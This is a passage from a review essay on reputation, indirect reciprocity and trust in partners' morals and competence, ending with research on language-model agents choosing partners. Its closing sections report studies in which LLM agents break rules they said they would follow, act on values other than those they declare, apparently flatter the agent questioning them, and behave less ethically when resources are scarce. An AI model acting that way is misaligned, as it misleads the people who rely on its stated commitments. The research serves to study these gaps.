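The first term compares how much the groups gain from cooperation among their own members, and the second compares how much help each group gets from the other. When stern judging competes with simple standing, the first term is close to zero. The second is positive for the stern judges because the more lenient simple-standing group approves of 83% of them, while they approve of only 75% of that group.

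If the groups use the same rule, the larger one normally takes over the population. Stern judging can start as a minority and displace any of the other three rules, except shunning when the benefit is low. Its followers win against those of simple standing by accepting more help than they give. As with Robin Hood's profitable code, this success is no reason to think the rule is right.

The result also depends on agents sharing opinions within groups. When agents with different rules judged privately, stern judging performed poorly and simple standing beat the other three rules over a range of benefits. Uchida and Sigmund found in 2010 that these two rules could coexist, which Kessinger and colleagues attribute to the absence of assessment errors in the model. In a population of discriminators that never err, everyone is good, so it makes no difference which rule an agent uses.

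Splitting a population also hurts when all the groups are stern judges. With b = 2c, discriminators can keep defectors out only if observers consider more than about 67% of agents good. Kessinger and colleagues' formula gives 96% with one group (their text gives 93%) and about 71% with two. With three groups, the same equations give about 65%, which is too low.

Cooperation recovers if agents mostly deal with their own group, whose opinions they share. When interactions between groups are rare enough, even five groups of stern judges can sustain cooperation. In the model, this isolation spreads because agents that avoid outsiders earn more and others copy them. The main exception is when dealing with outsiders is more rewarding than dealing with one's own group. Agents that choose partners by shared moral judgments could therefore split a market into closed groups, even if none of them is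 hostile to outsiders.

### Gossip

If agents disagree about who is good because their opinions are private, they can compare those opinions. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, note that models with public opinions and models with private opinions often lead to conflicting conclusions about the same rule. They discuss a model by Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin in which agents gossip between rounds. The longer the agents gossip, the closer the model comes to one with public opinions, and cooperation requires them to gossip for longer than a critical duration.

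Experiments with people suggest that gossip can be an inexpensive remedy. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had participants play four rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common fund. Some could send notes about other members to those members' future partners, and some could pay to reduce others' earnings. The option to gossip raised both cooperation and earnings, while the option to punish lowered earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation.

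Gossip spreads lies as easily as facts. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* notes that explanations linking gossip to cooperation assume the gossip contains real information. The title of another study, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, states a similar condition. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* observes that honest gossips also take a risk, because the target may find out who talked.

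Gossip causes a further problem when the judges use different rules. If Dogwood tells Cedar that Elm is bad, Cedar may lower its opinion of Elm even if Elm did what Cedar thinks is right. Dogwood could instead tell Cedar that Elm refused Birch, and Cedar could judge the act itself. This takes longer, and Cedar still has to find out what Birch had done. Reporting acts also can't bring the two judges' verdicts into agreement, and reporting verdicts can do so only if one judge gives up its own judgment.

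### Public institutions

In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) model a public institution that monitors agents and announces one reputation for each. Agents at first judge others for themselves, but can switch to using the institution's announcements. They find that agents can learn to follow the institution under all four rules, because agreement raises their payoffs, and that the practice is then hard to displace.

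An institution can also make fewer mistakes than a single judge. Suppose it asks three observers, each wrong 5% of the time, to judge a donor by the institution's current list, and announces the majority verdict. That verdict is wrong only if at least two observers err, which happens 0.7% of the time. Under stern judging, the institution would then consider more than 99% of discriminators good.

If agents share reputations and all treat a partner whose reputation they don't know as good, missing information does much less damage than confident disagreement. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learning agents see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treat the partner as good. Under image scoring, they can sustain cooperation if γq is greater than c/b, where γ measures how much they care about future rewards. With b = 5c and γ = 0.9, seeing the reputation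 in a little over 22% of encounters is enough. All the leading eight are stable in this model when agents always see the reputation and γ is greater than c/b.

Someone has to pay for monitoring, but agents can benefit from a shared list of reputations without contributing to it. In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) propose giving a bad image to anyone who doesn't pay, so that discriminators, who help only agents with a good image, refuse to help them. This stabilises cooperation in their model, but whether an agent counts as "good" then depends partly on whether it has paid the fee.

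A public mistake also does more harm to its victim than a private one. If 5% of private judges wrongly consider Birch bad, it can still trade with the other 95%, but if the institution wrongly lists it as bad, every discriminator refuses it until the next assessment. The average rate of wrongful refusal is the same, but with a public mistake one agent bears all of it at once.

A public list removes the effects of Cedar and Dogwood's disagreement by using one rule for both of them, either one of theirs or a third, but it doesn't settle which rule is right. An agent that objects to the rule can follow the list anyway, or keep its own opinions and lose some of the benefits of agreement.

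### Tolerance

Judges can instead keep their private opinions and be more lenient. Suppose that stern judges with e = 0.05 turn half of their bad verdicts into good ones at random. The earlier formula, adjusted for this change, shows that they consider 88% of discriminators and 58% of defectors good. In a population of discriminators, with b = 5 and c = 1, a discriminator then earns 3.5 per round and a defector 2.9, so defectors no longer do best.

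However, an unconditional cooperator now earns 3.6, because the judges forgive half of its gifts to bad recipients. Agents that stop discriminating are therefore slightly better off, and as they spread, defectors find more agents to exploit. Two of the leading eight went through a cycle like this in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* covers both forgiving verdicts and occasional help for agents the donor considers bad. Neither restored full cooperation among followers of the leading eight, and forgiving verdicts tended to add noise and let defectors spread.

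Judges could also base an agent's reputation on more than one act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) studies graded reputations, under which a single misunderstanding need not give a good agent a bad reputation.

The earlier formula shows how much judging donors on several acts can help stern judges. Suppose each judge considers a donor good if it judged at least three of the last five acts it saw to be right, and e is still 0.05. If everyone starts out good, the share considered good settles at about 99.9% instead of 50%, without any empathy, gossip or institution. Most disagreements about a single act disappear because the other four outweigh it. The conformity ratio in the asset market model has the same advantage, since it covers many trades.

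This protection has limits. If the share falls below about 83%, perhaps because a rumour has damaged many reputations at once, it starts declining to one half again. A longer record also lets agents cheat more without losing their good reputation. After five right acts, an agent can refuse two good recipients in a row, and observers that have made no mistakes will still consider it good.

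## How people weigh a partner's morals and competence

The agents in the reputation models only had to decide whether a partner deserved help. People choosing a broker or a babysitter also consider whether the person is good at the job, and psychologists have studied how they combine the two judgments. Evidence that people use moral information about a partner does not show that it improves their choices. They may also be favouring partners who agree with them, whether or not those partners behave well.

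### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research on trust at work follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model, which divides trustworthiness into three qualities. Ability means having the skills for the job. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, and not just for profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A conformity ratio measures something close to this kind of integrity, since it also depends on the judge's own principles.

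*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined the results of 132 samples of adults working on tasks, mostly people who had rated a boss or a co-worker. The table gives each quality's correlation with trust, corrected for measurement error. The weight is how many standard deviations trust differs by when that quality differs by one standard deviation and the other ratings stay the same. Trust propensity is the rater's general tendency to trust people.

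| Rating | Samples | People | Correlation with trust | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 18 | 3,885 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 20 | 3,326 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 35 | 7,284 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Trust propensity | 10 | 1,514 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The weight on ability is more than twice the weight on integrity, but the separate effects are hard to estimate because people who rate a boss highly on one quality usually do so on the others too. The three ratings correlate with each other at between 0.62 and 0.68. From the published correlations, we can calculate how much of the variation in trust the ratings account for: about 45% for ability alone, 47% for benevolence and integrity together, and 54% for all three. Adding the two character ratings to ability therefore improves the prediction by nine percentage points, slightly more than the seven gained by adding ability to the character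 ratings.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the raters. In *Unethical and Inept?* (2018), Stellar and Willer ran six studies in which 1,567 participants judged the competence of people who had, for example, cheated on a laboratory task. The moral information influenced participants' judgements of competence, although people generally believe that morals and competence are unrelated. A rating of ability may therefore already include a moral judgement, in which case nine points underestimates what morals contribute.

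The integrity scale has a different problem, because a high score can mean that a boss is honest, that the boss and the rater agree about values, or both. One of its standard questions is about whether the other person keeps their word, and another is about whether the rater likes their values.

Integrity also correlated more strongly with trust in leaders (0.67) than with trust in co-workers (0.13), though the co-worker figure comes from just four samples, whose results varied widely. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises count for more when one person has power over the other.

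People who trusted more also took more risks (a correlation of 0.42), such as delegating an important task or not monitoring the other person. They also did their own jobs somewhat better. These results concern the person who trusts, so they don't show whether the boss or co-worker deserved the trust. In many of the studies, the same people gave both sets of ratings at the same time, which can inflate the correlations and leaves it unclear whether good opinions lead to trust or the reverse.

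### Experiments on character and competence

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by controlling what participants learn about a partner. Many use the trust game, in which an investor receives some money and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, for example by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The investor gains by trusting a generous trustee and loses by trusting a selfish one.

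*When does competence matter?* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with modified trust games, in which a partner's competence reliably increased trust only when the partner also had a good character. This makes sense if people combine the two as Castelfranchi and Falcone proposed, by multiplying ability and willingness. Raising a partner's ability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.36 to the chance of success if the partner's willingness is 0.9, but only 0.08 if it is 0.2. Zheng and colleagues also found that assurance from the situation may replace good character. For example, a client might reasonably hire a brilliant but unscrupulous broker if a regulator checks every trade.

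So moral information can change how much a good performance record is worth. Adding separate scores for morals and competence would miss this effect. In a trust game, though, a dishonest trustee harms the investor, so even a purely selfish investor would want to know about the trustee's character. These experiments therefore do not show that people care how a partner treats anyone else.

How much people entrust to a partner also doesn't always reflect what they believe about that partner. In February 2026 the University of Cologne reported on a series of studies by Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, who compared trust in strangers' morality with trust in their abilities. To measure trust in ability, they invented a "Competence Game", in which participants bet money on whether a partner can pass a test, such as an intelligence test. People were more willing to bet on a stranger's morality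 than on a stranger's ability. Earlier studies had found that people trust strangers well beyond what they expect to get back, apparently because openly doubting someone is uncomfortable. The title of Graczyk's doctoral thesis, *I'd rather call you dumb than shady, or wouldn't I?* (2025), hints at why people might be more reluctant to show doubt about morals than about ability. Programs trading in a market would not have this reluctance unless somebody programmed it in.

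People also learn about a partner's morals from how that partner judges others. In *The impact of moral judgment on bystanders' interpersonal trust* (2025), bystanders had more trust in people who condemned a wrong than in people who approved of it or stayed neutral. Staying neutral earned no more trust than approving. Simpson, Harrell and Willer (2013), in *Hidden Paths from Morality to Cooperation*, argue that moral judgements can promote trustworthiness as well as trust.

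### Trusting people who refuse to sacrifice someone

If people draw conclusions from a single verdict, they may also draw them from the moral theory behind it. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this with American participants recruited online. The participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a man called Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They then learned what two other people thought Adam should do. One gave a typical consequentialist answer, accepting the sacrifice because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other gave an answer typical of people with a duty-based theory, rejecting the sacrifice because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

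Each participant then played the investor in a trust game and could send up to 30 cents. In the first version, the money was imaginary and everyone dealt with both partners. On average, participants sent 19 cents to the partner who rejected the sacrifice and 12 cents to the one who accepted it, and 80% would rather have played with the partner who rejected it. The gap in the amounts sent hardly changed in the second version, where the money was real and each participant dealt with only one partner, so that nobody could guess that the experimenters wanted a comparison.

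Everett and colleagues repeated the experiment with other dilemmas. In the trapdoor case, Adam drops the stranger onto the tracks by flipping a switch instead of pushing him. In the switch case, he diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In the soldier case, an officer must decide whether to stab a trapped, wounded comrade who begs not to be left for the enemy to torture to death.

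| Dilemma | Participants | Participants who accepted the killing | Sent to a partner who rejected it | Sent to a partner who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 27% | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 28% | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 39% | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 73% | 53% | 59% |
| Soldier | 145 | 75% | 51% | 64% |

The gap in the switch case falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the others are significant.

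Everett and colleagues later repeated the real-money experiment with 740 participants, half of whom read the switch dilemma. Among those who read the footbridge dilemma, the two partners' morality ratings differed by 1.42 standard deviations, but the amounts of money sent to them differed by only 0.31. Bostyn and Roets replicated the main result in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

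### Respect for persons or predictability

Everett and colleagues used the different dilemmas to find out why people prefer a partner who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants still preferred this partner in the trapdoor case, which involves no physical assault, so they were not just avoiding someone who would commit one. The researchers think what matters is whether the partner would use a person merely as a means. On the footbridge, the stranger's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the worker's death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Many people find this kind of harm easier to accept, and participants no longer preferred the partner who refused in that case.

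In the soldier case, respecting the person and obeying a rule lead to different choices. Someone who thinks killing is always wrong has to reject the stabbing, but the soldier seems to want it. Participants sent more money to the partner who accepted the stabbing. Everett and colleagues see this as support for contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it fits the terms people would fairly agree to as equals.

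They then ran a clearer version with 454 participants, in which the soldier explicitly asked either to be killed or not to be. Participants sent more to partners whose verdict respected his wishes. Among those partners, the ones who wanted to reduce suffering, thought killing wrong or wanted to honour the soldier's request received about the same amount. So these participants responded mostly to the verdict rather than to the moral theory behind it. An agent that publishes its principles may gain little trust from people who already agree with its verdicts.

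Another explanation is that people want partners they can predict. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out to Crockett that a consequentialist might in some circumstances decide to break the rule with you. Everett and colleagues similarly note that someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to rob you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. They also cite a proof by Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak that people can have a stable strategy of cooperating "without looking", meaning without first checking what they would give up by cooperating.

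Predictability doesn't explain all the results, though. The partner who thinks killing is always wrong is the easiest to predict in the soldier case, but received less money. In the switch case, this partner is as predictable as in the footbridge case but had no clear advantage. In another experiment, with 292 participants, some partners said they had found the footbridge decision very difficult. A consequentialist who hesitates should be harder to predict than one who finds the decision easy, but participants considered the hesitant one more moral. They didn't send this partner significantly more money. People may still value predictability, but apparently not in someone who reliably ignores what others want.

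### Preferring partners who agree

In every row of the table, the partner who agreed with most participants received more money. This would happen if people simply trusted those who shared their verdict, as people in other studies trusted agents with similar values.

Everett and colleagues reject this explanation, because participants who accepted the sacrifice on the footbridge did not favour the partner who agreed with them. With imaginary money, they even expected a larger share back from the partner who disagreed. Everett and colleagues think these participants probably preferred both people like themselves and people who reject the sacrifice, and that the two preferences cancelled out. The researchers doubt that the result arose because consequentialists are more impartial, since earlier work by Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept such sacrifices are not especially impartial.

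But only about 40 participants in the first real-money study accepted the sacrifice, roughly 20 for each partner. Even if they had favoured one partner as strongly as the full sample did, a test on a group this small would have detected it only about three times in ten. The last soldier experiment provides better evidence. When the soldier asked to be killed, 88% of participants thought it right to stab him. They still gave better ratings to a partner who wouldn't stab him than other participants gave to a partner who would stab a soldier asking to live. However, participants did not send significantly different amounts to these two partners.

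A later study, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023), varied the features of the dilemmas and found a much stronger effect of agreement. In dilemmas where somebody would die, participants who rejected the sacrifice trusted a like-minded partner 0.79 points more than one who disagreed, and for participants who accepted it the difference was 1.26 points. The features of the dilemma mattered far less. For example, whether anybody would die changed trust by only about a tenth of a point. Participants also had more trust in those who accepted a sacrifice when the benefit was large, and in those who rejected it when the benefit was small.

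If these figures also applied to Everett and colleagues' dilemmas, a partner who rejects the sacrifice would have an advantage only where more than about 61% of participants reject it themselves. In the footbridge case 72% rejected it, and in the switch case only 27% did, so agreement could explain much of the difference between the two. But Everett and colleagues also found an advantage in the trapdoor case, where the share was 61% and these figures predict none. The two studies also had different results on whether people who accept a sacrifice prefer partners who accept it too. Agreement probably accounts for a good part of the preference, but how much seems to vary with the dilemma.

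Surveys about public policy suggest that agreement matters most on issues people care about. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, sent questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. The questionnaires described an authority that used a fair or an unfair procedure and then either acted against an environmental risk or denied that action was needed. When the issue was morally important to people, the decision affected their trust, their willingness to cooperate and even how fair they thought the authority was, while the fairness of the procedure made no difference. When the issue was unimportant, the procedure affected trust and the decision did not. According to *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, which describes the theory behind this work, the relation between trust and perceived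 risk also depends on how familiar people are with the issue.

This makes it harder to judge a partner's conduct separately from whether one agrees with the partner. A client who cares deeply about nuclear power may call a broker unfair mainly because it bought EDF shares. The effect of agreement is less certain with machines, as Yokoi and Nakayachi's mixed results on self-driving cars suggest.

### Friends, leaders and brokers

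Consequentialists accept harming one person to save several, and most also think that everybody's welfare counts equally, so that a stranger's needs matter as much as a friend's. Trolley dilemmas test only the first commitment, which psychologists call instrumental harm, and not the second, impartial concern for others. Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept a trolley sacrifice are not especially impartial, so distrust of them is little evidence of how people would treat somebody with impartial concern.

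*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma...* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment that tested impartial concern more directly. Participants judged people who had to choose between volunteering for a cause and helping a family member. They preferred a friend or spouse who put family first, but a political leader who chose the cause. Capraro and colleagues explain the appeal of loyalty by noting that someone who helps everyone in the world has less help to give you.

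The same conflict comes up with brokers. A client might want a broker that puts her interests ahead of other people's, while the villagers near the mine would want one that counts theirs equally. Neither the client nor the villagers are mistaken about the broker's ethics. Everett and colleagues also expect preferences to depend on the role, since people look for warmth in a loved one and competence in a lawyer. A single ethical image can't show who is the best partner for every purpose, even if all the judges agree on what the partner believes.

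### Whether the partners deserve the trust

Everett and colleagues measured whom people trusted but not who was trustworthy. Capraro and colleagues measured both, using the trapdoor dilemma. In their trust game, the investor had $0.20 and could send all or none of it. If the investor sent it, the trustee received $0.60 and could return any part.

After exclusions, 168 people played as investors. Of those whose partner had rejected the sacrifice, 69.2% sent the money, compared with 57.7% of those whose partner had accepted it. Another 72 people answered the dilemma themselves and then played as trustees. Those who rejected the sacrifice returned 33.2% of the money, and those who accepted it returned 34.4%. An investor who sent 20 cents would get back an average of 19.9 cents from a trustee who rejected the sacrifice and 20.6 cents from one who accepted it, so choosing a partner by their moral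 judgement made almost no difference to what an investor earned.

In a second experiment, people who had answered the dilemma could give part of $0.20 to a stranger, while 695 others guessed how much they would give. The guesses averaged 24% for the consequentialists, who had accepted the sacrifice, and this was correct. For people who had rejected it, the guesses averaged 30%, but these people gave only 22%.

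Both halves of this result are less certain than the paper's title suggests. Capraro and colleagues report strong statistical evidence that investors trusted the two kinds of partner differently. But the printed coefficient, 0.21, doesn't match a gap of 11.5 percentage points, and the same test result appears again in the second experiment. *Correction* (2019), which corrects one of the graphs, confirms the two percentages. If investors had no preference, a gap this large would still arise about 12% of the time with groups of this size. The preference is probably real, since Everett and colleagues found it repeatedly, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

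The finding that the partners were equally trustworthy is based on only 38 trustees who rejected the sacrifice and 34 who accepted it. Starting from even odds, Capraro and colleagues calculate a 92% probability that there is no difference. But the margin of error on the share returned is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out the seven-point difference that investors expected in Everett and colleagues' first real-money study.

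The answer may also depend on the game. Capraro and colleagues describe an earlier replication with hypothetical money, in which others expected people who gave duty-based answers to be more trustworthy in a trust game, but they again were not. In a public goods game, where four players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, others expected them to contribute more, and they did. Moral judgements might therefore help people choose members for a group project but not someone to hold their money. One study with hypothetical money is weak evidence for this, especially since a pilot by Capraro and colleagues found no difference in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

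Other moral information can be more reliable. Everett and colleagues cite work by Jordan, Bloom and Rand, who found that people willing to punish unfairness towards others are trusted more and are more trustworthy. Punishing someone is an act that often requires personal sacrifice, unlike giving an opinion about a trolley problem.

Everett and colleagues suggest one way in which stating an opinion could also be risky. Someone who says that dishonesty is always wrong and then gets caught cheating looks like a hypocrite, while someone who says that it depends on the consequences can usually find an excuse. Endorsing a strict rule is therefore riskier for a cheat than for an honest person. But this only works if somebody can compare the person's words with their later conduct. In an anonymous one-off game, nobody can, so a cheat loses nothing by sounding strict. An insincere broker does take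 a risk if it condemns coal to a client who sees all its trades.

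## Partner choice among language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by describing a situation, listing the available actions and carrying out the one it picks. Such an agent can state moral principles, choose a partner from a written description and give reasons for its choice. But it can easily condemn coal, for example, without meaning it, and its actions may not match its statements.

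### Giving a model a moral theory

The simplest way to assign a value to a model is to put an instruction in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro told models, "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to" one of Schwartz's ten values. They then used a 40-item questionnaire to check whether the instruction had worked. A model scored close to 1 if it identified with descriptions of people who held the assigned value and with no others. With the best English wording, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 0.68. Under most wordings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many questions to get a score.

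Telling a model which moral theory to adopt is often not enough. In pilot sessions for *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), the instruction to "adopt a deontological perspective" (one based on duty) often produced vague answers, so the researchers gave each character a background and a set of opinions. With careful set-up, though, models can follow a given theory. In a validation study reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), two advisers built on GPT-4o, one duty-based and one utilitarian, gave answers that reliably matched the intended principles.

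Developers can also change the model itself through training. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that fits a chosen theory. On dilemmas not seen in training, the score for utilitarian reasoning rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and the score for duty-based reasoning from 0.21 to 0.66. Virtue ethics remained a problem. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead trains GPT-4o on examples of the best moves, calculated for a self-interested agent and for a morally motivated one, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first.

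### When acting morally has a cost

The ethical traders in the asset market never traded EDF, because their code derived every trade from their rules. A language model instead generates both its stated principles and its decisions as continuations of the text so far, so nothing guarantees that they agree.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures how often agents break rules they have said they will follow. Before each test, a judge rated the agent's stated commitment to following its rules on a scale from 1 to 5. Every agent scored at least 4 in every run, and the averages for the three models were between 4.90 and 4.98. Under pressure, the agents broke the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. These rates are low, but the stated commitments were almost no help in predicting which agents would break the rules. Asking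 about a specific rule might have been more informative, but the researchers did not try it.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds a similar gap in values. The values that ten models declared in a questionnaire only weakly matched those they acted on in a set of scenarios. The 47 people in the study were also inconsistent, but they differed from one another much more than the models did. The declared values of different models correlated at 0.85 to 1. A client who compared declarations, as in Chhogyal and colleagues' model of trust, would therefore have little basis for choosing among these language models.

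In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in situations where acting morally reduced their payoff. In one, the model runs a technology company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy. If only one of two competing companies does so, it gets 75% of the users. Other situations involve reporting earnings honestly to a business partner and making a cleaning product without harming the environment. Each situation was played as both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The models had no explicit goal, saw the other player's action after each round and remembered the last three rounds.

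The table compares these situations with the same games played without a moral context. A payoff of 100% means the model earned as much as it could in every round.

| Model | Cooperation without moral context | Cooperation with moral context | Payoff with moral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
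| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

Every model cooperated more when it had a moral reason to, but none did so consistently. The last two columns add up to about 100% because, in both games, a player always earns more in a given round by cooperating less. A client choosing a model to run her company by profits alone would therefore rank the models in the opposite order from a client who looked only at their morals. Newer models may behave differently, but the two rankings would still conflict because of the rules of the games.

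Backmann and colleagues' experiment involved no choice of partner. In the main tests, the other player either always cooperated or always defected. The researchers also cite earlier work in which moral training made models more cooperative but could make them easier for selfish opponents to exploit, as happened to Tennant and colleagues' prosocial learners.

An agent's conduct can also change with circumstances. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, placed 11 models in survival scenarios with a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Many of the models behaved less ethically when resources were scarce. An agent's good record under easy conditions may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior in a crisis.

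### Agents that rate each other

After testing their instructions, Sakamoto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to create pairs of agents, assigning each agent one of Schwartz's ten values. They covered all 55 possible pairings, including those in which both agents had the same value. Each pair talked for ten turns, either about hobbies or about what to prioritise in a house they would share. Each agent then received the conversation again and rated from 1 to 5 how far it could trust, rely on and entrust things to the other. The researchers repeated this ten times per pair and topic, in English and in Japanese.

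| Values of the two agents | English, housing | English, hobbies | Japanese, housing | Japanese, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Closely related | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither related nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

In English, agents with identical values trusted each other at least two points more than agents with opposed values. In Japanese, with the same model, the difference was less than one point. The value instructions also had less effect in Japanese in the questionnaire test, which may explain part of the gap between the languages. Trust also depended on which values an agent held, since agents with values such as benevolence and tradition tended to receive more trust than agents devoted to their own success.

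The researchers assigned every pair, and the experiment ended with the ratings, so the agents never chose partners. Each agent saw only what the other wrote, so it had no record of the other's conduct or performance.

Such ratings may be a poor substitute for choices. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) measured trust between copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) using a questionnaire, investment games, and a test of how easily one copy could persuade another. The questionnaire answers had either little correlation with the behavioural measures or a strongly negative one. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were flattering the other agent, which asked the questions itself. Sakamoto and colleagues' agents had less reason to flatter, but nobody has checked whether they would act on their ratings.

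### Choosing from descriptions

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave a host agent a task and short descriptions of six candidates, and had it pick one to work with. They told it that the candidates were equal in capability, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. Five candidates were each high on one of the Big Five personality traits, and the sixth was average on all of them. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

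Hosts without an assigned personality chose the conscientious candidate in 69% of 150 trials, the open one in 22% and the neurotic one in 9%. They picked the open candidate for every creative task. The neurotic candidate was popular only for analytical work, where hosts expected it to notice mistakes. In a further 225 trials, each host had one of the five marked personalities, and an identical candidate was always available. These hosts chose a partner like themselves less often than expected by chance.

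This is nearly the opposite of what Sakamoto and colleagues' ratings would suggest. The studies used different models, and one concerned personality and the other values. The hosts also had a task to complete, and an agent may rate a like-minded partner highly but still prefer to work with one that makes up for its own weaknesses.

Without a task, agents may go back to choosing partners like themselves. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents chose such partners from labelled lists. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), for example, the labels cover social characteristics and beliefs. But the 2026 study found that when agents could interact freely, lasting pairs depended on what the agents expressed in the moment, not on how similar their traits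 were.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, no host chose the agreeable candidate, the closest equivalent to a morally good one, in any of the 375 trials. Nothing in the tasks made kindness useful, and the hosts faced no consequences from their choice. A host might similarly disregard a candidate's ethics unless its instructions or past experience gave it a reason to consider them.

### Reputation and broken ties

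*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to deal with the partners they choose. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some prosocial and some self-interested, met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's reputation, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to that partner. It could also gossip to other agents. Agents knew about each other only from their own dealings and this gossip.

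The researchers used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
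| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference. Gossip made only a small one, perhaps because about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive and so gave little warning about bad partners. The contribution of partner choice is less clear, because each agent also kept a description of its own reputation, which may have encouraged it to cooperate whoever its partner was. Separating the two effects would require a version in which agents form reputations but cannot cut ties.

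These reputations also mix morals with performance. In one example, an agent is described as "too self-centered". This is a moral criticism, but a self-centred partner is also unprofitable in these games, so a selfish agent and a moral agent would both avoid it.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu and colleagues assign opponents to agents instead of letting them choose partners. The agents learn about their opponents only from public messages that earlier opponents wrote. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that gossip alone can sustain cooperation among these self-interested agents if they read the messages before deciding.

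Judging partners can also leave agents worse off. In the negotiations described in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents judged trustworthiness mainly by whether others were consistent and willing to compromise. Some agents then rejected offers from partners they distrusted, even though accepting would have been better for them than no deal.

### Four moral types in a simulated prehistoric society

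No published experiment seems to let language-model agents with consequentialist, duty-based and virtue-based theories choose one another as partners. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, a paper accepted for a 2026 conference, come closest. Their agents differ in whose welfare they care about:

- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
- Kin-focused agents also care about their relatives.
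- Reciprocal agents care about others who show a similar moral concern.
- Universal agents care about everyone, including selfish agents.

Each run began with two agents of each type in a hunter-gatherer society. Agents lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants or hunting. Hunting provides more food but can injure the hunter, and it is more likely to succeed in a group. Agents can also talk, share health, fight, rob each other and have offspring, who inherit their parents' type. They choose whom to help, whom to hunt with and whom to attack.

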